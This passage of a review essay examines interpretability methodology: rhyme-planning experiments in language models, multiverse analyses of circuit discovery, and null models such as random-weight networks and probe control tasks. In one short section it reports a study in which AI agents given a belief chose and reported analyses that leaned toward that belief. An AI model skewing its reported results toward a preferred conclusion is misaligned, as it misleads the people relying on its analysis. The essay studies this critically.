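| The same, but the last word is not "around" itself | 17 | 23 | 0.42 |
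| The last word rhymes, and "around" does not come before it | 20 | 4 | 0.001 |
| The last word rhymes, and "around" is nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 | 0.00001 |

A researcher who reported only the first row and its p-value could have claimed that the newline influences the rhyme. Jacopin reported no effect because he judged the registered count by whether the confidence intervals overlapped, and they did. The registered count is also flawed because steering puts "around" into the line, and a line that merely repeats the word at the end counts as a success. The second row excludes those lines, and the difference is no longer significant.

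The last two rows, where steering seems to make the new rhyme less likely, don't support Jacopin's conclusion that it removes changes of rhyme the model would have made on its own. Only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack "around", so very few could meet the last criterion. At the unsteered rate of 17 in 715, we would expect 0.4 such endings among 17 lines, so finding none is unsurprising. The second row is a fairer comparison because it doesn't exclude nearly every steered line from the start. Jacopin labels all the recounts exploratory.

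In the other three combinations, no more than four steered lines ended in the new rhyme. He calculated that the experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination. These limits are somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats the lines as independent, although they come from at most four poems per combination. Even so, an effect close to the original 70% would have been obvious.

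### Replacing everything at the newline

All these steering tests could have failed because Jacopin chose the wrong features, so he also used activation patching, which doesn't rely on features. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. He then copied the newline's state at every layer from one poem into the other and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

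With patching, the new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). The number of lines with the poem's own rhyme hardly changed (384 with patching, 357 without). Gemma rhymed in only 28% of unpatched lines, so if the newline completely controlled the rhyme, patching would have given about 350 lines the other poem's rhyme, far more than 11.

The newline did carry some information about the previous word. Its state differed between the two poems, and patching it made the model begin the new line with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times instead of 4. But the model made little or no use of this information for the rhyme. The result comes from one model because Llama rhymed in at most 8% of lines on these poems, too rarely for the test to work.

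### The last word of the line before

A model could find the rhyme at the newline or at the last word of the first line. In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activations for lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", from the average for lines with another, such as "-ight". Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. They point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at the last word.

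For each model, Maar and colleagues report the combination of layer and position that worked best. The winner's curse can't explain a shift that appears in all 23 models. But because the best position can differ between models, their main conclusion, that planning is "a universal mechanism", doesn't refer to one place. A model counts as planning whether the effective position is the last word or the newline.

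In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in 14 models by patching. They copied the states from a poem whose first line ended in, say, "fear" into a poem whose first line ended in "fright". The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the word from the source poem ("fear" in this example) when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
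|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Ten smaller models | 1% to 87% | 0% to 7% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched the model one layer at a time, the last word mattered in the early layers, but the newline had the larger effect from about layer 30, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. These figures come from only five pairs of poems, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. But the gap between 67% and at most 7% is too large for that variation to explain, and steering gave the same pattern in the three largest models.

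Neither size nor tokenization alone explains the difference. Gemma2 9B responds to steering at the newline, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times as large, does not. Gemma models split the comma and the newline into two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama merge them into one, but Gemma-3-12B scored 0% despite the split.

Using probes, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each of the three families. A study that used only probes would have wrongly confirmed the newline claim for Qwen and Llama, which make almost no use of that information.

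Jacopin's patching test left the last word of the third line in place, so Gemma 2 2B could still use it for the rhyme. The result is evidence against the newline as the source of the rhyme, but it doesn't show whether the model used that word early enough to plan the line it was writing or only when it produced the final word.

### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Steering at the last word of the first line can't show whether the model plans its rhyme either. It changes the model's representation of the word it has to rhyme with, so even a model that improvises would write a different rhyme. Evidence of planning has to come from the words before the rhyme.

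Maar and colleagues looked for this evidence by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to "light". In every model, the word supplied belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. This suggests that models write towards a rhyme, but the steering may also have affected what the lines were about. A direction calculated from lines that end in "night" and "light" could encode the meaning of those words as well as their sound, and a line about the night is likely to end in "night" even if the model didn't plan the rhyme.

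Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to prepare the text for it. They studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their clearest results come from a task much simpler than poetry. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. When a model wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activity of the features for the planned word by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features did not.

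On rhyming couplets, the same models did little planning. When the researchers steered rhyme features at the end of the first line, using strengths they had found by hand, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%. But the words leading up to the rhyme in the steered line made the new rhyme no more likely than those in the original line did. The models seemed to look back for the rhyme only near the end of the second line. These couplet results are closer to improvisation, although Jacopin describes the work as reproducing rhyme planning. The larger models did show hints of short-range planning, sometimes preparing a phrase such as "in the night".

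Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and, unlike Hanna and Ameisen, found that the wording prepared for the rhyme. A difference between the tests could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while comparing the two versions of the line, which could have hidden a smaller contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line before testing the wording.

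### When one position is not enough

Most of these experiments change the model at one position. If the change has no effect, the information may be somewhere else or spread over several positions. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, May 2026) reports a clear case in in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in the prompt, such as "cat" followed by "CAT".

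In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy. But when Cheng and Zhang replaced the state at that token with the average state from another task, the model never switched tasks, whichever of the 28 layers they changed. The same was true of the first token of the new question. Setting the state at the last example token to zero in layer 14 didn't reduce accuracy. These are only two positions, but a researcher might well have chosen them based on a probe.

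By contrast, replacing the states at all the example answers together at layer 8 made the model switch from repeating a word to capitalising it in 94% of 50 trials. But that pair of tasks was among the best, and the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%. Switching worked mainly when the answers to both tasks had a similar format. Even adding a full stop to the capitalised word reduced the switch rate to zero.

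Cheng and Zhang conclude that the best place to intervene is about 30% of the way through the network. In the main model, they tried replacing several positions at only four layers (8, 12, 14 and 16). Layer 8 worked best, so the true peak could be earlier.

Rhyme information can also be at more than one position. When Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma3 27B from attending to only the last word or only the newline, it still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both. A plan spread over several positions in a similar way could remain after a patch to the newline alone.

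The same uncertainty affects one of Hanna and Ameisen's side experiments. A probe on the last token of a prompt could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. Patching in that token's state from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models had not planned the animal, and the vague sentences leading up to it support this interpretation. But the patch alone can't rule out a plan stored across several tokens.

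### Why "not recovered" does not mean "refuted"

Jacopin says that he did not recover the newline site or the newline plan, but he does not claim to have refuted them, and I think he is right not to. He estimates that his models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they rhyme much less reliably, so they may not plan rhymes at all.

Jacopin's steering also differed from the original. The features he suppressed were already inactive at the position where steering worked, so suppressing them could not remove a plan and only pushed the model in the opposite direction. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features that were active at the newline. They found such features in only about half of their poems, so Jacopin's search, which used one poem per combination, could also miss a plan that the model makes only some of the time.

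The Gemma-3-27B result is more direct evidence for the original finding than the small models' results are against it. It shows, with a different method and another company's model, that a rhyme can depend on the newline. The same study shows that this dependence is unusual among open models, so the claim about Claude should not be extended to language models in general.

Testing the claim about Claude itself would require access to that model and to Anthropic's transcoder. A direct test would inject the same features into new poems, at both the newline and the last word. It would use random features as a control and a fixed rule for whether "hare" counts as "rabbit".

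## How far does a circuit's location move when defensible settings change?

The rhyme studies used different models, poems and methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their disagreement. A multiverse analysis isolates the effect of method by running every defensible combination of settings on the same model and task. The largest such analysis of a circuit, from August 2026, covers one sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Two combinations of settings picked at random gave different descriptions of the circuit 73% of the time.

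Differences in circuit size account for much of that figure. When two circuits were the same size, they were in different parts of the network in about 27% of cases on average, but the rate differed greatly between small and large circuits.

### Every combination of choices

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for choices in data processing in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. For instance, three ways to define fertile days and four ways to exclude participants turn one set of raw data into 12 datasets, each of which can give a different result. Their example was a finding by Durante and colleagues, who counted days 7 to 14 as fertile. In the original analysis, the link between fertility and women's religiosity depended on whether they were in a relationship (p = 0.012), according to a talk by Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019). Steegen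 and colleagues argue that relying on just one of these datasets can be misleading.

In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published the specification curve, a way to display results from many specifications. A specification is one complete combination of settings. The curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and a chart below it marks the settings that produced each one. A reader can see whether, for example, all the positive estimates come from the same outcome measure.

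Neither method shows which specification is right. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) note that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. The results also depend on which options the researcher includes, and a poor option can make a solid finding look fragile.

### Why a circuit depends on how researchers test it

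The GPT-2 study used a standard task called indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the correct next word is "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable (or "ablate") the rest of the network and check how much higher the circuit still scores "Mary" than "John". They can replace the disabled activations with zeros, averages over similar sentences, or activations from a sentence with different names.

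Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same. In its original evaluation, the GPT-2 circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues disabled individual connections instead of whole components, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

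The result also depends on whether we average before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 0.5 in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 points and 1 point. Averaging the margins first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

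These choices can also determine what belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny, hand-built network that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries each character's position to a later component. That information is the same for every input, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the information, and the network fails. Both results are correct, because the first test detects only connections whose information varies between inputs, while the second detects connections the network needs even if their information never varies.

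### More than one right circuit

More than one circuit can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and searched exhaustively for circuits that reproduced the networks' behaviour. One network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, contained 85 circuits that made no errors. Such circuits can't be told apart by their inputs and outputs alone, and according to *How far can observation take us*, a forum post, adding inputs far from the training data doesn't solve the problem.

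The later paper on statistical estimation by Méloux and colleagues separates the problem of having several equally good circuits from instability, where the circuit changes when the data or settings change. More data can reduce instability, but it can't make one of several equally good circuits the right one.

They measured instability with the Jaccard index, the number of edges (connections) that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 when they redrew the examples from the same dataset and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.80 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

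Changing the method had a larger effect in some cases. On a task about comparing years, six of the seven settings tried on a small Llama model produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of examples. Yet one of those six circuits had 10 edges, another had 28, and the two shared only three. Researchers judging them by error rate would have had no reason to prefer either one.

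### Measuring disagreement with a flip rate

The GPT-2 study covered seven kinds of choice, including the metric for a circuit's performance and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and a preregistered plan fixed all 15,840 specifications. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. The study examines whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description.

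Because a circuit is a set of edges and not a number, the study used a fixed program to convert each one into a short claim about its size and the layers where it is concentrated. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate is the share of pairs of specifications whose claims differ. If N specifications produce claims and n_c of them make claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

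with the sum running over all the claims. Suppose ten specifications produce claims. Five place the behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and two in the middle. There are 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

In the GPT-2 study, two analysts' claims differed in 73.2% of pairs, about what we would expect if there were four equally common claims (75%). The most common claim came from 41.1% of the specifications. Of the two most common claims, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. The metric had the most influence, but analysts who used the same metric still made different claims in 59.4% of pairs, so agreeing on one setting would not be enough to make their claims match.

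### Small circuits and large ones

The seven choices determined the circuit's size, which varied from 10 edges to 10,000. Since the claim includes the circuit's size, two circuits in the same layers can produce different claims. When the study compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claim, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

The table shows the flip rate at each size. The last column gives the rate for random circuits with the same number of edges.

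| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Nearly nine in ten same-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits, so the 27.1% is mostly an average of 45% for the small circuits and zero for the large ones. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, a change of settings moved the circuit to a different band of layers in roughly half of the pairs. At 5,000 edges or more it never did, probably because circuits that large extend through most of the network.

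A low flip rate is reassuring only if the claim could easily have been different, so the random circuits help to interpret these rates. Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits agreed with one another more than random ones did, so the methods were detecting something about where the behaviour is. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more, because a large random sample of edges is spread across the network in much the same way every time and so always produces the same uninformative claim.

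Differences in circuit size also explain the study's most striking figure, a median overlap (Jaccard index) of 4% between circuits. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is only 10/10,000, or 0.1%. If every smaller circuit in the table were part of every larger one, and circuits of equal size were identical, the median over all pairs would still be only 5%. The 4% is therefore almost no evidence that the methods identify different edges as important.

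### The study by its own standard

The study tests one model on one task, which its author names as the limitation most likely to change the result. A replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, is registered with a planned grid of 924 cells, but it had not run when the study appeared. The author promises to report the outcome either way. Until then, the 73.2% figure applies only to GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary, and can't be taken as the reliability of circuits in general.

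Another weakness is that 52.3% of the specifications produced no claim, and some metrics lost many more than others. The flip rate therefore gives extra weight to the metrics that lost fewer, and a different rule for discarding circuits could have raised or lowered it. The author had fixed the rule in advance, so they did not adjust for the imbalance. One of the seven search objectives documented in the software library released by Miller and colleagues didn't run on this task.

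Including the defensible methods that the library leaves out would lower the flip rate if those methods mostly gave the most common claim, so their omission doesn't support the author's description of the rate as a lower bound.

I am more concerned about whether all the surviving circuits are accurate enough to support a claim. Their average accuracy rose with size, from 51% to 95%. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one, 51% is barely better than guessing, and few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation. A third of the specifications produced circuits with only 10 edges. The circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges are better evidence of a real problem, because they tended to be more accurate and their claims still differed about half the time, but they come from only 12% of the surviving specifications.

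The study also proposes a procedure for anyone who wants to rely on a circuit. The analyst lists the defensible settings, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and reports what share of the settings supports the claim. A regulator who tolerated 10% disagreement would accept a claim only if at least 90% of the settings supported it. The most common claim in the study had support from 41.1% of the settings. The procedure requires someone to decide which settings are defensible, but not which one is correct.

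### Can different circuits be one mechanism?

Two circuits can contain different edges and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so after A B C D … A B C, they should write D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture of all four. Using three sets of examples for each of the five conditions, they extracted 75 circuits across the five models.

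One method for finding circuits starts with the whole network and removes an edge whenever its removal changes the predictions by less than a threshold. The choice of which edges to keep can be arbitrary. If two edges can carry the same information, removing one does no harm, but the other then becomes essential, and a tiny difference in the data can decide which one remains.

In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Two circuits from the same band, extracted with different examples, had an index of only 0.39, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words in different places.

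Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the common core) and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on words in the band they came from and by 73.3 points on words in the other bands, so they helped almost as much outside their own band. The same number of random edges added 1 point. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and a full circuit. Copying the model's internal state from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another also changed the answer to match the source at least 94% of the time.

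The tests could have detected a real difference. The team trained six small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. Using the same procedure, the team found that these circuits differed in function as well as structure.

But the circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits extracted with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more edges.

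The GPT-2 study uses its own data to argue against the idea that its circuits are one mechanism in different forms. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. They agreed on 60% of examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, which is hardly more often than circuits with unrelated errors would agree. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size.

This reply exposes a weakness in one of Makou and colleagues' checks. They report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was 88% to 96%, depending on the model, so from accuracy alone we would expect them to agree on about 79% to 92% of examples, even if their errors were unrelated.

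But a low kappa doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. At the smallest sizes, the GPT-2 study compares circuits that barely perform the task and may have no working mechanism to share. At the largest sizes, the circuits are right 95% of the time and differ only in their rare errors. Two circuits could copy the name in the same way and still fail on different sentences because their less important edges differ. The experiments with added edges and copied states test function more directly, and the reply doesn't address them.

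Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method fixed and changed the words, whereas the GPT-2 study changed the method. When Makou and colleagues tried a second search method, the circuits it found had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 with the originals. In the models above 160 million parameters, however, this method's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy at the same size as the originals, so the two methods did not produce equally good circuits. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to test whether the edges shared by well-performing circuits from different settings are enough for the task.

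Even if one mechanism underlies all the circuits, a single circuit is an unreliable basis for a claim about location. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same frequency band. Repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that recur, as Makou and colleagues recommend, is more reliable. In that model, the edges common to all conditions involved all 25 attention heads that attend back to the word to be copied. Researchers can therefore identify the core components of this behaviour with some confidence, but not the token at which the copying happens, because the method includes or excludes each edge for the whole text.

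### AI agents as a crowd of analysts

A multiverse contains only the options that its designer thought of. Another approach is to give many analysts the same data and see what they do. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) uses AI agents instead of human analysts. Each agent received a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report.

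Agents with opposite beliefs reported different results from the same data. On the immigration question, the gap between them was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next. The gap widened further when the agents chose what to report. Opposing agents still reached different conclusions after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link with welfare attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports.

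The agents' logs also contain other analyses they could have reported. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, and 71% of the estimates were negative. From these, they calculate an m-value for any published result, which is twice the share of analyses at least as extreme in the same direction. If 66 of the 4,392 are at least as extreme in the same direction as the published result, the share is 1.5% and the m-value is 0.03. By this measure, 13.5% of the human results were in the most extreme 5% of the collected analyses.

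A small m-value shows that an analysis is unusual, but not necessarily wrong. An analyst who corrects for a problem that everyone else overlooks will also get one. The reference collection also depends on the agents and their instructions, although a second model from another company gave very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.93).

Researchers could use agents in the same way to choose settings for circuits, but agents that can see the results may choose settings that lead to a particular one. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 finance papers, prevents this by having one agent fix the whole grid of specifications before any agent estimates an alternative. But a fixed list misses some choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 analytical choices from AI analysts and found that about a third did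 not fit a standard list, including one that changed a conclusion. A team could let agents explore one dataset freely to find the options, then fix the grid and run it on new data.

Agents can run such studies for little money when the analysis needs little computing. Each run of 100 analyses by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68, and the whole immigration collection cost about $100. For circuits, most of the computing goes to running the model. Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) for a project with 75 main circuits, or roughly ten hours per circuit. At that rate, 15,840 specifications would take more than 150,000 hours, even for these models, which are tiny by current standards. Approximate search methods are faster, but Méloux and colleagues found that the one they tested made the importance scores of individual edges even less consistent from one example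 to the next.

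## What should a claim about location be compared with?

The flip rates in the GPT-2 study were hard to interpret until the author compared them with those of random circuits of the same size. This kind of comparison is called a null model. The researcher builds a case where the claimed structure is absent by construction, runs the same method on it and sees what the method still finds.

Null models differ in what they remove, so a claim can pass one and fail another. A network with random weights, a popular choice for language models, is often a poor test of a claim about location because beating it shows only that training made a difference. A researcher who says that layer 22 is special also has to compare it with other layers of the same trained model.

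### The salmon and the random network

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis standard at the time, with no correction for multiple tests, found voxels that seemed to respond to the task. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so even a threshold of p = 0.001 would let about 130 through by chance. The fish is a null model because any "activity" in it must come from noise and the method. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about corrections.

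Méloux and colleagues applied the lesson to language models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). Instead of a dead salmon, they used BERT, an early language model from Google, with its trained weights replaced by random ones. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the reviewer's positive or negative verdict. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted the verdict better than chance.

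They deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with it. A max-statistic test would rule them out. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it may well be real. Even a random network gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, and some of that difference remains after the random layers. The activations then contain the sentiment because the text does, even though the network has learned nothing.

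In a larger test, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences and compared the trained BERT with 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so it may still add something that the test was too weak to confirm.

### When several explanations fit equally well

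Méloux and colleagues argue that the deeper problem, which also explains their 85 error-free XOR circuits, is that the data fit more than one explanation. Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix this. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input (0 or 1) into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting B to 0 does not change the output, because A still carries the input. A researcher who runs this test will find that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly and may conclude that the computation is at A, while a colleague who started by testing B alone would place it at B.

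We can't choose between the two circuits by preferring the smaller one, because they are the same size, but we can test them with a different intervention. If we force A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 shows in the same way that the circuit with only A is wrong, so only the circuit with both units is right every time. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

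The random BERT does not illustrate this problem. By Méloux and colleagues' own classification, it combines uncorrected testing with a mismatch between what the probe measures (the information is present) and what the researcher claims (the model computes it). Null models help with both, but they help much less with A and B, since either circuit would easily beat a random one.

### Random weights and shuffled weights

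Replacing a model's weights with random ones removes everything it learned but keeps the architecture and the input text. Researchers can also keep the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Méloux and colleagues did this with Pythia-160m, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers, and trained layers did only slightly better than random ones. Much of the location information that probes found in the trained model was therefore available before the first layer.

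When probes predicted each word's part of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. This doesn't establish where grammatical information is located, because a significant result in one layer and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two layers differ. Méloux and colleagues also warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information.

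Random weights usually have the wrong scale as well as the wrong arrangement. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix fixes the scale, because it changes only the position of each value. If a result differs between the trained and shuffled networks, the arrangement of the weights matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a similar control, drawing new values with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. On several measures, these networks resembled the trained model more than its untrained version did. Researchers who compared the trained model only with its untrained version could therefore mistake a difference in scale for the effect of learning. Shuffling is slightly stricter than redrawing because it also keeps any unusually large weights.

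Méloux and colleagues list two variants that need no retraining. Rotating the activations at random keeps all the information that a linear probe can use but changes what each coordinate means, so it suits claims about single neurons and is useless for claims about layers. Randomising one block and leaving the rest intact is closer to a test of location, provided the researcher repeats this for each of the other blocks. Twenty random draws are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just below 0.05, but a search over layers still needs the max-statistic correction.

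### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels, as in the max-statistic test, leaves the trained model and its activations unchanged. If a probe does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, the activations contain information about the labels, but the model may not have computed it. The random BERT would probably pass this test for sentiment.

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might be number 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

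They tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The two probes on layer 1 are equally accurate, but the neural network probe could have memorised most of its answers. The comparison between layers matters more for claims about location. Layer 1 scores higher on accuracy but layer 2 scores higher on selectivity, perhaps because a word's identity is easier to recover from layer 1. A researcher could defend either measure, and which layer "represents grammar best" depends on the one they choose.

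*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a random task. Activations that identify the word also make the control task easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, so that memorising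 counts against the probe. It reports that this method needs less tuning.

In reasoning traces, position is the obvious shortcut for a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a reasoning trace would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the trace a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the advantage of early positions in the shuffled comparison. All 50 probes still did better with the real labels. Their average lead was 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the labels had been shuffled across the whole trace, the lead would also have included the effect of position.

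### Matched tokens and matched directions

A claim about certain tokens should be tested by comparing them with other tokens from the same traces, matched for position, frequency and type. Suppose that erasing a token in the first tenth of a trace lowers accuracy by 8 points, and erasing one anywhere else lowers it by 2, whatever the token's entropy. If 40% of high-entropy tokens are in the first tenth, erasing one lowers accuracy by 4.4 points on average. Erasing a token chosen at random lowers it by 2.6 points on average, because only 10% of all tokens are in the first tenth. High-entropy tokens therefore look about 70% more important, although entropy has no effect, and matching for position removes the difference.

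Frequency matters because a model can easily do without rare words, as the experiment that blocked "thinking tokens" showed. Type matters because digits, connectives and punctuation serve different functions. The random pruning baselines for shortened traces didn't match for type, so the researchers needed a separate comparison with digits. A claim that holds under all three matches shows that the chosen tokens differ from similar ones in similar places.

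A comparison can match tokens too closely. If nearly every "wait" has high entropy, there are few low-entropy uses to compare with the rest. Where both exist, comparing high-entropy uses of "wait" with low-entropy ones is the cleanest test of whether entropy itself matters, because the word is the same.

For steering, the equivalent null is to add a random vector of the same size at the same layer and position, which keeps the strength of the intervention but removes the direction's meaning. A result that beats this null shows that the particular direction matters, but not that the position does.

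How researchers draw the random direction also matters. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions may barely overlap with those the model uses. Drawing it to match the observed spread of the activations gives a harder test.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

The best-known dispute over random weights concerns sparse autoencoders, which resemble the transcoders in the rhyme studies but are trained to reconstruct a layer's own activations. Researchers have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activates it, then score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active.

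Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. High scores therefore depend on consistent input and don't require a trained network.

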